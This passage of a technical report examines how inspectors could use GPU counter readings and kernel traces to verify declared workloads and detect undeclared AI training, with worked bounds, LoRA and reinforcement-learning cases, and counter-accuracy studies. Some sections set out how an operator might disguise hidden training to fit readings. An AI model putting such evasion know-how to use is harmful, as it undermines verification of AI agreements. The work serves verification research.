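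The eight GPUs in the decode example couldn't train the whole model this way. The gradients, the averages and the two copies of the weights take up 16 bytes per weight, or 1,120 gigabytes, and eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory. The operator would have to use more GPUs, move some of the data to the host's memory, or train only part of the model.

Suppose the operator divides the optimizer's work equally among 64 H100s in eight such servers. Each GPU updates 1.09 billion weights, reading 15.3 gigabytes and writing the same amount, which takes at least 9.1 milliseconds. During that time, memory bandwidth is close to saturation, the tensor cores are idle, and reads and writes are about equal. Decode never sustains that combination, although copying a large block of memory would.

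The inspector will have trouble finding those 9 milliseconds. If each training step processes 4 million tokens, the forward and backward passes take at least 26.5 seconds, about 2,900 times as long as the optimizer. The optimizer step also barely changes the one-second reading that contains it. If the rest of the training keeps memory 30% busy, the GPU already moves about a terabyte in that second, and the optimizer adds only 3%. The optimizer is easier to see when training steps are smaller. At 64,000 tokens per step, it would take up about 2% of the time.

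The rest of training has no distinctive read-write ratio either. A forward multiplication reads the activations (the model's working values) and the weights, and writes a result. The two matching backward multiplications read and write matrices of the same three sizes. The three kernels together read each size twice and write it once, so the ratio is 2 to 1. Prefill can have the same ratio. For example, it is 2 to 1 with 8,192 tokens for the three large multiplications in a feed-forward block of Llama 3.1 70B, which make up most of each layer's arithmetic. The ratio therefore distinguishes training well from decode but poorly from prefill.

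### NVLink traffic

The backward pass adds arithmetic as well as communication, so it does not make training's NVLink traffic clearly different from that of inference. This way of splitting a model, introduced in *Megatron-LM* (2019), needs two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Training therefore doubles the communication per token and triples the arithmetic.

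To calculate the counter readings, the inspector needs the size of each message. *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (2025) gives it as the number of tokens multiplied by the model's width. A 70-billion-parameter model has a width of 8,192, so at two bytes per number, each token adds 16 kilobytes. In the common ring algorithm, GPUs pass pieces of the message around a circle, and each of *P* GPUs sends 2(*P* − 1)/*P* times the message size, or 1.75 times for eight GPUs.

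| Per GPU and token | Decode | Training |
|---|---:|---:|
| All-reduces per layer | 2 | 4 |
| Bytes sent over NVLink | 4.6 MB | 9.2 MB |
| Operations | 17.5 billion | 52.5 billion |
| Bytes sent per million operations | 262 | 175 |

Decode sends only 1.5 times as many bytes per operation as training. If training repeats the whole forward pass, including its all-reduces, to save memory, the ratio falls to 1.33.

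The counter reports bytes per second, and by that measure decode and training can be even closer. Decode sends about 56 gigabytes a second at its shortest step of 5.2 milliseconds. Training sends about 69 at 40% of peak arithmetic speed, which is within the range Pedersen and colleagues call healthy. The delays Chiu measured would reduce decode to between 33 and 40 gigabytes a second, but training at about 20% of peak would fall in the same range.

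These calculations assume that both workloads use the ring algorithm, but they may not. According to *SiFAR* (2026), most serving programs use one of two other methods when responses must be fast. In the one-shot method, which they generally use for small messages, each GPU fetches the entire message from every other GPU. With eight GPUs, each one sends seven times the message size, four times as much as in a ring. If decode used this method and training used a ring, decode would send six times as many bytes per operation.

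The traffic can also be lower than in a ring. *TokenWeave* (2025) describes how the switches that connect Hopper GPUs can do the addition themselves. Chiu saw NVIDIA's communication library use this method for six GPUs and a ring for two and four. With six GPUs, the library's benchmark reported a "bus bandwidth" of 443 gigabytes a second, but the actual traffic on each link was closer to 266. The figures differ because the benchmark applies the ring formula whatever the method. If decode used the switches and training used a ring, decode would send slightly fewer bytes per operation than training.

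The message format also affects the expected counter readings. *Demystifying NVSHMEM* (2026) describes a low-latency protocol that follows the design of NVIDIA's main communication library. It sends two pieces of data and two flags in every 16 bytes, so about half the traffic is flags. A related protocol uses 8 of every 128 bytes for flags.

An inspector who knows the method can still predict the traffic. *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference* (2025) compares its formulas with the number and total size of messages observed on four GPUs. For example, when the answer to a 128-token prompt grows from 128 to 512 tokens, the formula gives 2.5 times as much communication, which matches the measurements. NVLink readings can thus help test a detailed claim about how a model was served. They are much less useful for telling inference from training when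 the operator can choose the algorithm or divide the training among the GPUs differently.

### Why predictions are inexact

The formula 2*MNK* gives the number of operations that the multiplication needs, but the GPU often does more. Its software divides the result into rectangular tiles, and the tensor cores do as much work for a partly filled tile at the edge as for a full one. In an example from NVIDIA, a matrix slightly too large for its tiles needs 0.39% more arithmetic by the formula than one that fits exactly, but the GPU does 50% more. Pedersen and colleagues measured the excess on H100s and GB200s. For square matrices of at least 4,096 rows, it averaged 2–3% when the dimensions were multiples of 128 and about 5% otherwise. For matrices with fewer than 512 rows, it could exceed 50%.

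Decode is especially prone to this error because it handles few tokens at once. The 16-token multiplication in the first trace excerpt had a calculated tensor activity of 6%. If the software used tiles 64 rows high, the tensor cores would do four times the necessary work and the reading would be about 25%.

The trace may contain the information needed to correct for this. NVIDIA's newer matrix kernels, called nvJet, have the tile dimensions in their names. Pedersen and colleagues used these names to calculate how many operations the hardware would perform, and their results were within 1,000 operations of the Nsight Compute count in every case tested. Other kernel families don't show all the necessary details, so the inspector would have to run those kernels to find them.

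The number of tiles also affects SM activity. An A100 that runs one tile on each of its 108 SMs finishes 108 tiles in one round. With 117 tiles, it needs a second round in which only 9 SMs have work, so the kernel takes nearly twice as long and average SM activity should be about 54%. It may also be possible to check individual SMs. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting What NVIDIA Profilers Hide*, found that NVIDIA's profiling software collects a separate count for every SM before combining them, and they built a tool that recovers the separate counts. When they ran a kernel with 114 blocks on 64 SMs, 50 of the SMs stayed busy 1.8 times as long as the other 14, as expected if those 50 had two blocks each and the rest had one.

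Memory traffic is harder to predict than arithmetic. ATPESC's *Tools Roofline* (2026), course material from a supercomputing school at Argonne National Laboratory, warns that the bytes moved to and from main memory can be very different from the bytes a program requests. In the 64-token example, the activations and the result total less than 5 megabytes, so they could stay in the H100's 50-megabyte cache between kernels. For this reason, *Running VLAs at Real-time Speed* (2025), which calculates the fastest possible run time for a robot-control model, counts only the weights. The weights in the example are over nine times as large as the cache, so most of them have to come from main memory each time. Even if the cache started full of the right weights, fetching the rest would take 125 microseconds.

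Kernel fusion, which combines several operations in one kernel, can remove much more traffic. Suppose the 8,192-token multiplication is followed by a separate kernel that applies a simple function to every number in the result. That kernel reads 470 megabytes and writes the same amount. If the multiplication applies the function before writing its result, this extra traffic disappears, and the total for the two operations falls from 2.0 gigabytes to 1.1. The inspector therefore has to find out what each kernel in the trace does, and a name like "matmul_fp16" may not be enough to tell.

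Overlap also complicates the calculation of the shortest possible duration. If the 8,192-token and 64-token multiplications run one after the other, their minimum times add up to 4.03 milliseconds. If they overlap, the GPU can fetch weights for the second while it calculates the first, and the minimum falls to 3.92 milliseconds. For work that may overlap, the inspector should total the arithmetic and the memory traffic separately, calculate the minimum time for each total, and take the longer of the two.

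A change of number format may leave the readings almost unchanged. With 8-bit weights and 8-bit arithmetic, the decode step in the 70-billion-parameter example reads half as many bytes and does its arithmetic twice as fast. The shortest step falls from 5.2 to 2.6 milliseconds, but tensor activity stays at 22%. With 8-bit weights and 16-bit arithmetic, which is also common, tensor activity would be 43%. The DCGM fields for separate formats may not show which format was used, because Pedersen and colleagues found that NVIDIA's software can send work in TF32, a format for 32-bit data, to kernels that make heavy use of the 16-bit tensor pipeline.

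Recomputation causes no error if the trace lists every kernel, since the list includes the repeated forward passes, but it becomes a problem if the inspector instead calculates the work from a description of the model. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a trace-based benchmark, calculates work this way for PyTorch. Its tool estimates the operations per token from the model's size, number of layers and sequence length, as listed on a "workload card". If the operator fills in the card, the result depends on the operator's honesty and care.

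Pedersen and colleagues show how large such errors can be even when no one is being dishonest. In one training job on 288 GPUs, the training software reported 54% of peak arithmetic speed, while the counters implied 26%. For parts of the model, the software's calculation used matrix sizes much larger than the real ones. Correcting this lowered its figure to 18%, which was still 8 percentage points away from the counter-based figure. In another job, the software reported 26% and the counters implied 34%, because the software's formula left out recomputation. Including it raised the reported figure to 33%.

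### How accurate performance models are

To judge whether a claimed duration is too long, an inspector needs a better estimate than the roofline limit. GPU performance models, which engineers developed to choose hardware and plan large jobs, can provide one. Engineers usually measure the models' error as the average percentage difference between predicted and measured time.

Wang and colleagues compared their model, ForeSight, with eleven other methods on nine NVIDIA GPUs, using 50 kernels that came mostly from language-model inference. They also varied the conditions, for example by slowing the clock or restricting a kernel to some of the SMs.

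| Method | Average error, all supported GPUs | Average error, H100 SXM |
|---|---:|---:|
| ForeSight | 8.3% | 7.8% |
| Habitat | 14.1% | 16.3% |
| PipeWeave | 31.7% | 24.4% |
| Accel-Sim | 32.3% | 16.3% |
| Roofline from datasheet figures | 34.3% | 37.2% |
| NeuSight | 311% | 362% |

Accel-Sim simulates the chip cycle by cycle. It doesn't support Blackwell, the newest of the four GPU generations in the test, so its overall figure covers only six of the nine GPUs. PipeWeave and NeuSight use machine learning and supported only some of the test kernels. The simple roofline calculation did about as well as PipeWeave and far better than NeuSight.

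Developers tend to report better results for their own models than others find. *PipeWeave* (2026) gives an average error of 6.1% for kernels, about a fifth of what Wang and colleagues measured. The difference may be partly because Wang and colleagues tested under conditions an inspector would rarely meet, such as GPUs with most of their SMs switched off. ForeSight's 8.3% also comes from its developers, so it calls for the same caution.

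*Microbenchmark-Driven Analytical Performance Modeling Across Modern GPU Architectures* (2026) reports worse results for the roofline model, with errors above 95% on modern kernels, partly because chips don't sustain their published speeds. NVIDIA's B200 has a published tensor peak of 2,250 trillion operations a second but sustains 1,100–1,400 trillion, and its memory sustains 6.8–7.1 of its published 8 terabytes a second. The paper estimates that this makes the predicted time too short by a factor of 1.5 to 2, so most of a 95% error must come from elsewhere, such as delays between stages of a kernel. The roofline model is much more accurate for large matrix multiplications on an H100, which usually reach 80–85% of the chip's peak, according to *How To Scale Your Model*.

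Predictions for whole jobs can be more accurate than predictions for single kernels, because some of the errors cancel. ForeSight's average error was 2.0% for a complete run of 64 requests to an 8-billion-parameter model on an H20, a GPU related to the H100. The other methods' errors ranged from 14% to 137%, mainly because they mispredicted the attention kernels, which read the KV cache. For training, *Efficient Fine-Grained GPU Performance Modeling for Distributed Deep Learning of LLM* (2025) reports average errors of 5.0% on one cluster and 9.4% on another, with communication the hardest part to predict.

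These models need different amounts of input data. *WattGPU* (Fadel Argerich, Fürst and Patiño-Martínez, 2026) uses only public information about the language model and the GPU. Its median error for response times is at most 8.5% on GPUs or language models left out of the training data, and a roofline estimate does two to four times worse. *KernelSight-LM* (2026) has one version that needs only the datasheet and another that also uses measurements from the target GPU, including delays caused by the host. ForeSight must first profile each kernel on a real GPU, which typically takes about three minutes.

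An inspector usually knows which GPU the operator used and may be able to obtain one, in which case it would be simpler to run the declared kernels and time them. Habitat scales a measured time to different hardware. Wang and colleagues found that its error was 1.1% on an H100 when nothing was changed, so there was hardly anything to scale. This suggests that a kernel's duration is repeatable to within about 1%, at least on the same chip under the same conditions.

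Tensor activity is easier to predict than duration because the trace already records how long each kernel ran. Pedersen and colleagues tested the relationship on 500 matrix multiplications of random shapes in each format, using the tensor counter and the clock speed to estimate the share of peak arithmetic speed. After they corrected for tile padding, every 16-bit estimate on the H100 was within 2 percentage points of the true value, and the average error was 0.06 points.

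Agreement was much looser for real training jobs. Across 608 jobs on H100s, the estimate from the counters differed from the training software's own figure by 6.2 percentage points on average, and by more than 10 points for about a fifth of the jobs. These results include 82 jobs in which the software had miscounted its operations. The software calculated its figures from the model's design, without a list of kernels, so a complete and honest trace should allow a closer match.

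## How many different traces fit the same readings

An astronomical number of different traces usually fit the same readings. If a GPU runs one kernel 900 times and another 100 times in a second, the runs can come in about 10¹³⁹ different orders, and the one-second readings would be practically the same for all of them. Most of these differences don't matter to an inspector, who needs to know how much training the GPU could have done without changing the readings. If the readings are genuine, fairly simple algebra can put a limit on that amount.

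### Readings as a linear system

Suppose an inspector sorts an H100's work into four classes, each with a fixed effect on the counters while it runs. The figures below are round numbers, and those for decode are close to the ones calculated above.

| Class | Tensor activity | Memory activity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Decode | 15% | 60% |
| Prefill | 75% | 30% |
| Training | 60% | 30% |
| Idle | 0% | 0% |

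Let *d*, *p*, *t* and *i* be the shares of a day that the GPU spends on decode, prefill, training and idling. The day's average readings, in per cent, then give two equations, and the shares must add up to the whole day:

15*d* + 75*p* + 60*t* = tensor activity

60*d* + 30*p* + 30*t* = memory activity

*d* + *p* + *t* + *i* = 1

Three equations can't fix four unknowns, so different days can have identical readings.

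| | Serving only | Serving and training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Decode | 52% | 48% |
| Prefill | 28% | 0% |
| Training | 0% | 36% |
| Idle | 20% | 16% |
| **Tensor activity** | **28.8%** | **28.8%** |
| **Memory activity** | **39.6%** | **39.6%** |

On the second day, the GPU trained for more than eight and a half hours. Every mixture of the two days also fits the same readings. For every 9 percentage points that training rises, prefill falls by 7 points, and decode and idle time fall by 1 point each.

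Real workloads have far more than four classes of kernel, and each class adds an unknown. Adding a counter provides another useful equation only if the counter carries new information. SM activity and graphics-engine activity, for example, often rise and fall together, so having both may help little more than having one.

### The most training that could fit

The inspector can still find the largest value of *t* that satisfies the equations with no negative shares. This is a linear program, a standard type of problem that a computer can solve almost instantly even with thousands of unknowns. The largest value here is 36%, because at that point no prefill remains to trade for training. The smallest is zero, so the readings can't establish whether any training took place, but they do rule out training for more than 36% of the day.

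Measurement error widens the range. If each reading could be off by 2 percentage points, the maximum rises to about 41%.

The result also depends on the list of classes. The inspector might have overlooked work that keeps memory 75% busy and leaves the tensor cores idle, as frequent optimizer steps would. If the list included such work, the forward and backward passes of training could take up 48% of the day and account for all the tensor activity. A bound from a linear program can therefore be wrong if the inspector doesn't know every kind of work the GPU can run.

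*CounterPoint* (Lindsay, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) uses closely related geometry to study ordinary processors. A user describes the paths that an instruction can take through the chip and the counters that each path increases. The software works out which readings some combination of those paths could produce, and tests whether the measured readings are among them. Some readings from Intel's Haswell processors were not. Researchers had long assumed that a cache used in translating memory addresses could never miss more often than the processor began a full address lookup, but the counters showed that it sometimes did. The error was in the accepted description of the chip rather than in the readings, and an inspector's table of classes could be wrong in the same way.

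### A cap on the day's operations

The simplest bound needs no classes at all. Suppose an H100's tensor activity averages 10% over a day. Using the calculation of peak speed from the previous section, the most that the GPU can have done in those 86,400 seconds is

0.10 × 132 × 4,096 × 1.83 billion × 86,400 ≈ 8.5 × 10¹⁸

operations in BF16, the 16-bit format that most training uses. In the 8-bit format FP8, the maximum is twice as high, about 1.7 × 10¹⁹. Since the tensor reading doesn't depend on the number format, an inspector who can't establish the format has to use the higher figure.

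A record of the clock speed can lower the cap. If the clock averaged 1,352 MHz, as it did in the sustained H100 test by Pedersen and colleagues, the BF16 figure falls to about 6.3 × 10¹⁸.

The cap covers only the tensor cores. An H100's ordinary arithmetic units run at up to 1,980 MHz and do up to 256 32-bit operations per SM per cycle, a sixteenth of the tensor rate. At full speed for a day, they could add 5.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, two-thirds of the BF16 cap. Training this way would be very inefficient, but an inspector who wants a cap on all arithmetic should also collect DCGM's readings for those units.

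These totals are useful because, as *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains, an agreement can set its threshold in total operations or in operations per second. For example, a US executive order temporarily required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 10,000 H100s with 10% tensor activity would need more than three years to do that many operations in BF16, or about 19 months in FP8. The inspector could therefore rule out a run of that size on the cluster in any one month without knowing what the GPUs were computing. The cap rises in proportion to tensor activity and the number of GPUs, so it is much less informative for a large, busy cluster.

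Subtracting the declared work tightens the cap only if that work really took place. If the trace accounts for 9.5 of the 10 percentage points, subtraction would leave at most 0.5 points for anything else, or about 4 × 10¹⁷ BF16 operations. But in the example with four classes, an operator who trained for 36% of the day could declare the serving-only mixture, and subtraction would leave nothing. Kimpson and colleagues state the same assumption in their analysis of power readings, and note that a power meter can't confirm it.

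Their results also show how much a genuine tensor counter would add to a power meter. In their worst case for an A100, the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in its declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work might use a faster format. It falls to 0.059 under several further restrictions, such as re-running the declared work and limiting hidden work to types they measured. If the counter on an H100 shows 10% tensor activity, total tensor work is at most 0.1 of the machine's BF16 capacity, or 0.2 if the work is in FP8.

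The meter does worse because the energy per operation varies more than the number of operations per cycle. On the A100, the energy varied about 13-fold between number formats and almost twofold with the values of the numbers. An H100's tensor operations per cycle vary only fourfold between TF32 and FP8, and not at all with the values.

### Shorter windows

If the inspector divides the day into shorter windows, each window has its own set of equations. Suppose that on the serving-only day, 52 of 100 equal windows have the readings expected from pure decode, 28 have those expected from pure prefill and 20 have those of an idle GPU. With the four classes above, no mixture that includes training fits any of these windows, so the maximum training share falls from 36% to zero.

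That result is too optimistic for real GPUs, because some training may produce the same readings as prefill. If so, all 28 prefill windows could be training. The readings in the decode and idle windows would still rule out most training there, because they show too little tensor core activity.

The benefit of shorter windows depends on how the server schedules its work. If it alternates between prefill and decode many times a second, every window could show 28.8% and 39.6%, and the maximum would stay at 36%. DCGM's windows are too long to separate such phases. Nsight Systems can take up to 200,000 readings a second, according to a reply in *GPU utilization*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, though some GPUs can't sustain that rate. At 200,000 readings a second, several would fall within a single 28-microsecond kernel.

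Shorter windows don't lower the cap on total operations, because a one-second reading already includes every burst within that second.

### More counters

NVLink traffic could distinguish the two example days. By the ring-algorithm figures from the previous section, decode sends about 39 gigabytes a second at 15% tensor activity. Prefill sends the same number of bytes per operation, so it sends about 195 gigabytes a second at 75%. Training sends about 104 at 60%. The serving-only day would average 75 gigabytes a second and the day with training 56. Adding average NVLink traffic as a fourth equation gives the system a single solution.

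The solution stops being unique when the inspector allows for other ways of running each job. Training that divides the model differently among GPUs has different NVLink traffic, and so does serving with another communication method. Each variant adds a class with its own unknown. A detailed declaration helps because the inspector can test the particular methods the operator says it used.

When Lindsay and colleagues leave out a counter, the set of acceptable readings becomes looser and can include readings that the full set of counters would have ruled out. But their processors can measure only four to eight events at a time, and multiplexing more of them adds noise. Once 19 counters were active, the noise kept them from telling with 99% confidence whether the readings violated one representative rule. They recover some of the lost precision by using correlations between counters, since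 events with a common cause tend to vary together.

### Agreement across many GPUs

A large training job also has to fit the readings of every GPU it uses. Suppose a job divides each layer among eight GPUs, which must then work in step. According to the readings, seven of them could each have trained for at most 36% of an hour, and the eighth for at most 6%. If the inspector treats the GPUs separately, the maximum total is 258% of one GPU's hour. But if the job needed all eight, none could have trained for longer than the eighth, so the maximum falls to 48%. This lower maximum doesn't apply if the other seven could have run the job without the eighth.

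Communication between servers provides another test. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the main difference is that copies of a model that train together must share their gradients, whereas copies that serve different users have no need to exchange results. If eight servers each train one copy of the 70-billion-parameter model and use a ring to combine 16-bit gradients, each of the 64 GPUs sends about 31 gigabytes to other servers per training step, all at roughly the same time.

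Some serving systems also send a lot of data between servers. If one server handles prefill and another handles decode, the KV cache for a 4,096-token prompt has to move between them, which transfers about 170 megabytes per GPU. Around 180 such prompts would produce as much traffic as the gradients in one training step, but the timing would differ because each cache can move as soon as its own prompt is ready.

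The same report warns that advances in distributed training, which reduce or delay communication between servers, may make this test ineffective. It also lists simultaneous changes across many GPUs, such as when a run starts or saves its progress, but says an operator could probably disguise these with little loss of performance.

### What readings can't reveal about purpose

Even a perfect reconstruction of the kernels would not reveal what the work was for. Tensor cores take the same number of cycles to multiply two matrices whether the numbers come from a poem, a patient's records or a weapon design. The values affect power use and so can change the clock speed slightly, but an inspector couldn't recover the data from the clock speed.

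Software that sorts workloads by their counter readings usually doesn't label them by purpose. In the Kempner Institute's *Workload Classification & Health States*, for example, a GPU is "memory-bound" if memory activity is at least 50% and SM activity is below 50%, and "compute-heavy" only if SM activity is at least 80%. Both labels help a research institute find inefficient jobs, and either could apply to training or inference.

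The purpose of a computation can also depend on what happens to its output. A model that solves a maths problem does the same computation whether the solution goes to a student, into a test of the model's ability or into the training data for its successor. If an agreement treats these uses differently, the inspector needs evidence from outside the GPU, such as records of where the output went.

### Prefill and the forward pass of training

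The forward pass of training is the hardest part to tell from serving. *DeltaServe* (Chen, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes prefill and the forward pass of one common form of fine-tuning as the same computation, except that training keeps the activations for the backward pass. Keeping them affects memory use more than memory traffic. Even if training saves only one 16-bit activation vector per layer, a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192 needs 1.3 megabytes per token, four times the size of the KV cache from prefill. A reading of memory in use might show this, but serving programs often reserve most of the GPU's memory in advance.

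Kernel names used to help distinguish training from serving, because the two kinds of program generally used different kernels. Developers now have a reason to remove that difference, since small rounding discrepancies between the two programs can disrupt reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on answers it generated itself. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes importing the serving program's exact forward operations into a training program and adding backward passes for them. *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) goes further by making forward calculations match bit for bit across training, prefill and decode, which slowed each training step by 25% in a test on eight H100s.

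Backward passes remain a sign of training, but some training has none. In an evolution strategy, a program makes many slightly altered versions of a model, scores their answers, and shifts the weights towards the versions that did best. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) points out that this requires only forward passes. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used the method to fine-tune all the weights of models with billions of parameters. An inspector therefore can't treat a lack of backward passes as proof that no training took place, although the cap on total operations still applies.

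### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning resembles serving for most of its running time. In each step, the model generates answers to a batch of problems, a program or another model scores them, and the training program updates the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The system then copies the new weights to the GPUs that generate answers.

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which generation took about 70%, 85% and more than 90% of each step. In the paper's own tests, the share was 49% for ordinary answers and 58% for long chains of reasoning. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports 65–72%. Generation uses the same software as serving, and *SortedRL* (2026) notes that memory bandwidth limits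 generation speed, as it does in serving.

Suppose a GPU spends 70% of its time on generation, 20% on training passes and 10% waiting. With the example figures for decode and training, tensor activity averages 22.5% and memory activity 48%. A GPU that serves a model, with 72% of its time on decode, 16% on prefill and 12% idle, would have the same averages. The training passes take a fifth of the time but account for more than half of the tensor activity, so an inspector who considered only hours would underestimate the amount of training.

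Shorter windows can separate the phases if the phases take turns on the same GPUs. In Jiang's test without the matching kernels, each step had nearly 10 minutes of generation and more than 8 minutes of training, so even readings taken every ten seconds would show both. Many systems instead overlap the phases or give each its own GPUs. With separate GPUs, the ones that only generate answers run no training passes.

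Weight updates may still distinguish those GPUs from ordinary servers. If eight of them hold a 70-billion-parameter model in 16-bit format, each has to receive 17.5 gigabytes of new weights after every update. An ordinary server loads its weights once and keeps them until the operator changes the model. The inspector could look for repeated transfers of that size in the PCIe and NVLink readings.

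Whether generating answers counts towards the training total depends on the agreement. If it does, the inspector has to know what the answers were for, which the counters can't show. If only the weight updates count, the tensor cap is a valid upper limit but may be much too high, because it includes the operations used to generate answers.

### Fine-tuning a few parameters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* finds that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, but falls behind when the dataset is too large for the added weights to absorb. In reinforcement learning, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1, the smallest possible setting.

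LoRA removes several of the usual signs of training that an inspector could look for. It needs no gradients for the original weights, which saves a third of the arithmetic. This agrees with Hugging Face's guide to reproducing the results, *LoRA Without Regret*, which says LoRA takes about 67% of the computation of full fine-tuning.

The optimizer step takes very little time with rank-1 LoRA. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model then has about 3 million trainable weights, and an H100 can read and write 28 bytes for each in about 25 microseconds. Doing the same for all the model's weights would take 67 milliseconds at one H100's memory bandwidth. Weight updates during reinforcement learning also shrink to a few megabytes.

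With LoRA, memory capacity isn't much of an obstacle either. According to Thinking Machines Lab, full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many chips as running the same model, while LoRA needs only slightly more. The earlier argument that eight H100s lack the memory to train a 70-billion-parameter model therefore doesn't apply to LoRA.

The daily cap can rule out a huge training run on 10,000 GPUs, but it can't rule out a useful fine-tuning run on one GPU because that job is so small. One of the lab's reinforcement-learning experiments used about 10,000 maths problems with 32 answers each. For an 8-billion-parameter model, generating a token takes about 16 billion operations, and training on it with LoRA takes another 32 billion. At 10% tensor activity, one H100 could do enough BF16 operations in a day to generate and train on all 320,000 answers, at an average of about 550 tokens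 each.

### Training and serving on the same GPU

A GPU can also train a model in the gaps between users' requests. The DeltaServe software by Chen and colleagues does this openly, to use capacity that would otherwise be idle. Average load was about 60% of capacity in a representative 20 minutes of records from a coding assistant run by the software company Nutanix. DeltaServe adds LoRA training examples to the same batches as users' prompts, and a separate process runs the backward passes and yields when new requests arrive. In a test based on the Nutanix records, it met every response-time target, so users would have seen no slow responses.

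Even an accurate trace may not show how much work went to serving users and how much went to training. One multiplication may process user tokens and training tokens together, and the trace then has a single entry for both. To divide the work, an inspector needs to know how many tokens of each kind were in the batch, and neither the matrix shapes nor the counters contain that information.

The total is easier to check. Suppose a GPU spends 45% of its time on decode, 15% on prefill and 40% idle. With the example figures, tensor activity should be 18% and memory activity 31.5%. If training fills three-quarters of the idle time, the readings rise to 36% and 40.5%. An operator who correctly reported the serving work but left out the training would account for only half the tensor activity.

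With these four classes, only one serving-only mixture fits the higher readings. It is about 48% decode, 38% prefill and 13% idle time, with more than 2.5 times as much prefill as actually took place.

### The cost of making a false claim fit

That extra prefill makes a false claim harder to support, because someone must have sent the prompts, and they should have left evidence elsewhere, such as in customers' bills, network traffic or the service's reported token counts. An inspector who has an independent count could add it to the linear program as another equation. If the operator's own staff sent the prompts, though, there may be no outside customer to ask.

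If a false trace fits the readings, the operator should be able to find it without much trouble, since it can solve the same equations as the inspector and may know more about how its software behaves. Cheating is harder when there are few plausible traces to choose from. The claimed trace has to fit every counter in every window, and when work spans many GPUs, the claims for each GPU have to agree with the others.

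An operator might instead change the real work to match a more innocent claim, but this could slow the training or waste computing time. The loss is hard to predict from the equations alone because they allow mixtures of work that no real program could achieve. For power readings, Kimpson and colleagues found a worst-case bound of 1.16 machines' worth of hidden work, but the most they hid in actual runs was 0.41. The second figure comes from the schedules they tested, so a determined operator might hide more.

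How hard it is to hide a job also depends on its size. Hiding a training run that needs thousands of GPUs for months requires falsifying the account of a large share of the cluster's work in every window and keeping it consistent with outside records. Hiding a small LoRA run may only require slightly overstating the serving work on one GPU for one day, and the overstatement could easily be smaller than the error in the inspector's calculation.

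## When a mismatch is error and when it is evidence

A software trace and GPU counter readings rarely agree exactly even when neither has been falsified, so an inspector has to know how large a gap can arise without cheating. An inspector who sets the limit for acceptable gaps too low will keep accusing honest operators, but a higher limit gives a dishonest operator more room to hide work. Studies of counter accuracy help set the limit, provided the operator hasn't altered the readings.

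### Early lessons from CPU counters

Much of what engineers know about counter errors comes from CPUs. Weaver, Terpstra and Moore (2021) extended a 2013 paper on counters in Intel and AMD chips in *Non-Determinism and Overcount on Modern Hardware Performance Counter Implementations*. They wrote a test program of more than 200 million instructions in assembly language so that they could work out the correct counts from the code. They ran it ten times on each of eleven machines.

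They found two kinds of error. Some counters were non-deterministic, giving different totals on identical runs, mainly because of interrupts, in which the processor breaks off to handle something else, such as a timer tick. Most events gained one extra count per interrupt. Other counters overcounted by the same amount every time, for instance because they registered certain instructions twice. An inspector can measure a constant surplus once and subtract it, but has to average out random variation or tolerate it.

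Counters with similar names can also measure different things. The same program registered 1.8 million multiplications on one AMD processor and about 70 million on another. The first counter counted completed operations of one type, and the second counted everything sent to the multiplication unit.

*The Challenges, Pitfalls, and Perils of Using Hardware Performance Counters for Security* (Das, Werner and colleagues, 2019) reviews 41 security papers that used CPU counters, for example to detect malware. Only four acknowledged that counts vary between identical runs, and none corrected for it. The paper also reports new tests on three generations of Intel processors. In one test, a program used a single repeating instruction to store data a million times. The counter should have registered 1,000,007 instructions but showed 253. When the program used an ordinary loop instead, the count was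 only 245 too high out of two million. The larger error therefore seems to come from the way the chip counts repeating instructions, and an analyst who didn't know about it could easily suspect that most of the program had never run.

Another problem was that many detectors didn't save the counts when the processor switched between programs, so events from one program ended up in another's record. Fixing this raised a malware classifier's accuracy score by about 8 percentage points on average, and by 32 points for one family of malware. Such mixing is less of a problem for a GPU inspector, who wants to know about any undeclared program on the chip, because a whole-device reading includes that program's work.

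### Gaps in power readings

GPU power readings have a different weakness. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) tested nvidia-smi on more than 70 GPUs, including ten A100s and ten H100s. They ran a load that switched between busy and idle at precise intervals, then worked out what kind of averaging would produce the readings. For about 20 GPUs they had on hand, they could also use a separate power meter.

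On the A100 and H100, the sensor averaged power over 25 milliseconds in every 100 and missed the other 75. Repeated runs of one kernel on an A100 gave readings from 80 to 200 watts. When the load repeated every 100 milliseconds, the error in measured energy had a standard deviation of up to 30%. Adding short pauses, so that the sensor sampled different parts of the load, reduced this to less than 5%.

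Yang and colleagues also found that the sensor was accurate to about ±5% of the reading, whereas NVIDIA's documentation listed ±5 watts. For a GPU drawing 700 watts, 5% is 35 watts. The error was consistent for each GPU but differed between GPUs of the same model, so an inspector would have to calibrate each GPU separately.

Later drivers offer a choice of readings. On the H100, the default reading is now a one-second average, and the "instant" reading uses the 25-millisecond window. *PowerSensor3* (2025) notes that even the instant reading updates only about ten times a second. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) finds the one-second average too slow for short decode periods and uses the GPU's running total of energy instead.

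The tensor counter accumulates continuously and doesn't have these gaps, so an inspector shouldn't use the 30% figure to excuse a mismatch in tensor activity.

### Accuracy on Hopper and Blackwell

The best evidence on the tensor counter comes from Pedersen and colleagues, who tested 3,500 matrix multiplications in total on the H100 (Hopper) and a GB200 (Blackwell). The table gives the average error in percentage points, before and after correction for tile padding.

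| GPU and number format | Before correction | After correction | Within 2 points after correction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| H100, 16-bit | 1.90 | 0.06 | 100% |
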